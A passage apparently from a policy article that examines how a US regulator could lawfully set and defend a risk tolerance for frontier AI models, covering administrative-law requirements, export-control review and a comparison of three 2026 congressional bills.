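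One of the five judges in the majority, William Rehnquist, thought that Congress had acted unlawfully by letting an official choose how much safety to require. But in 2001 the Court unanimously upheld the part of the Clean Air Act that has the Environmental Protection Agency set limits to protect public health, and held that Congress needn't specify how much pollution is too much. Congress could therefore let a regulator set the tolerance for AI risk, provided the law gave the regulator a principle to follow.

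### What a regulator would have to show

Suppose a US regulator refuses to approve Heron because its estimated $6 million in extra losses exceeds a cutoff of $5 million. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can overturn an "arbitrary" decision. The regulator would have to explain why it considers $10 million dangerous and why it halved that figure to allow for error. The court would judge the explanation by the evidence and reasons the regulator had when it made the decision, so the regulator couldn't commission a study afterwards to support the number. The regulator would have to show that it chose $5 million for reasons connected to the evidence, but not that $5 million was better than $4 million or $6 million.

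The regulator would also have to treat similar models alike or explain the difference. Anthropic objected to the June directive partly on these grounds, arguing that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. Without a published cutoff, nobody can tell whether the government would have applied that standard to everyone.

Next, the developer needs a chance to contest the decision. When an agency makes a general rule, it normally has to publish a draft and respond to comments, and companies can then challenge the result in court. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of these requirements, including the usual court review. A company can still sue only on narrower grounds, such as a constitutional claim. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department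 instead used export controls, relying on an existing law that offers companies few protections. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to make that power subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Independent checks matter even where a court is unlikely to intervene. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A government can publish a limit such as "no more than 5 per cent" while keeping the test questions secret, because the reasons for classifying the questions don't apply to the limit.

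Finally, a limit needs a review date. The Clean Air Act requires a review of air quality limits every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. But drafting a rule, taking comments and answering them often takes more than a year, so a regulator that followed the full procedure for every change would always be behind. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of these steps, though they let outsiders find errors. A compromise would be to use the full procedure for the tolerance, which should change slowly, and a faster one for the tests and pass marks derived from it.

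### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals to write federal review into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could remain in force.

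| Bill | Who tests the models | Standard for approval |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block any that seem unacceptably dangerous |

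The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into a formal licensing regime. A developer would at least know that it needed permission and which law required it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model without a binding standard, so they would have to justify each refusal from scratch. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the benzene case requires, because the government would have to write its standards before applying them. But someone at the Commerce Department would still have to choose the tolerance, meaning how much risk makes a model "unacceptably dangerous", as Hashim and colleagues put it.

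The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. Developers would then propose at least some of the numbers, as they do under the EU's Code, but a public body could require them to set limits.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would by then complete tasks 32 times as long as they can today, and a limit based on today's tests would need revising before anyone had applied it. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could stop a model while developers had no federal standards to help them predict when that might happen.
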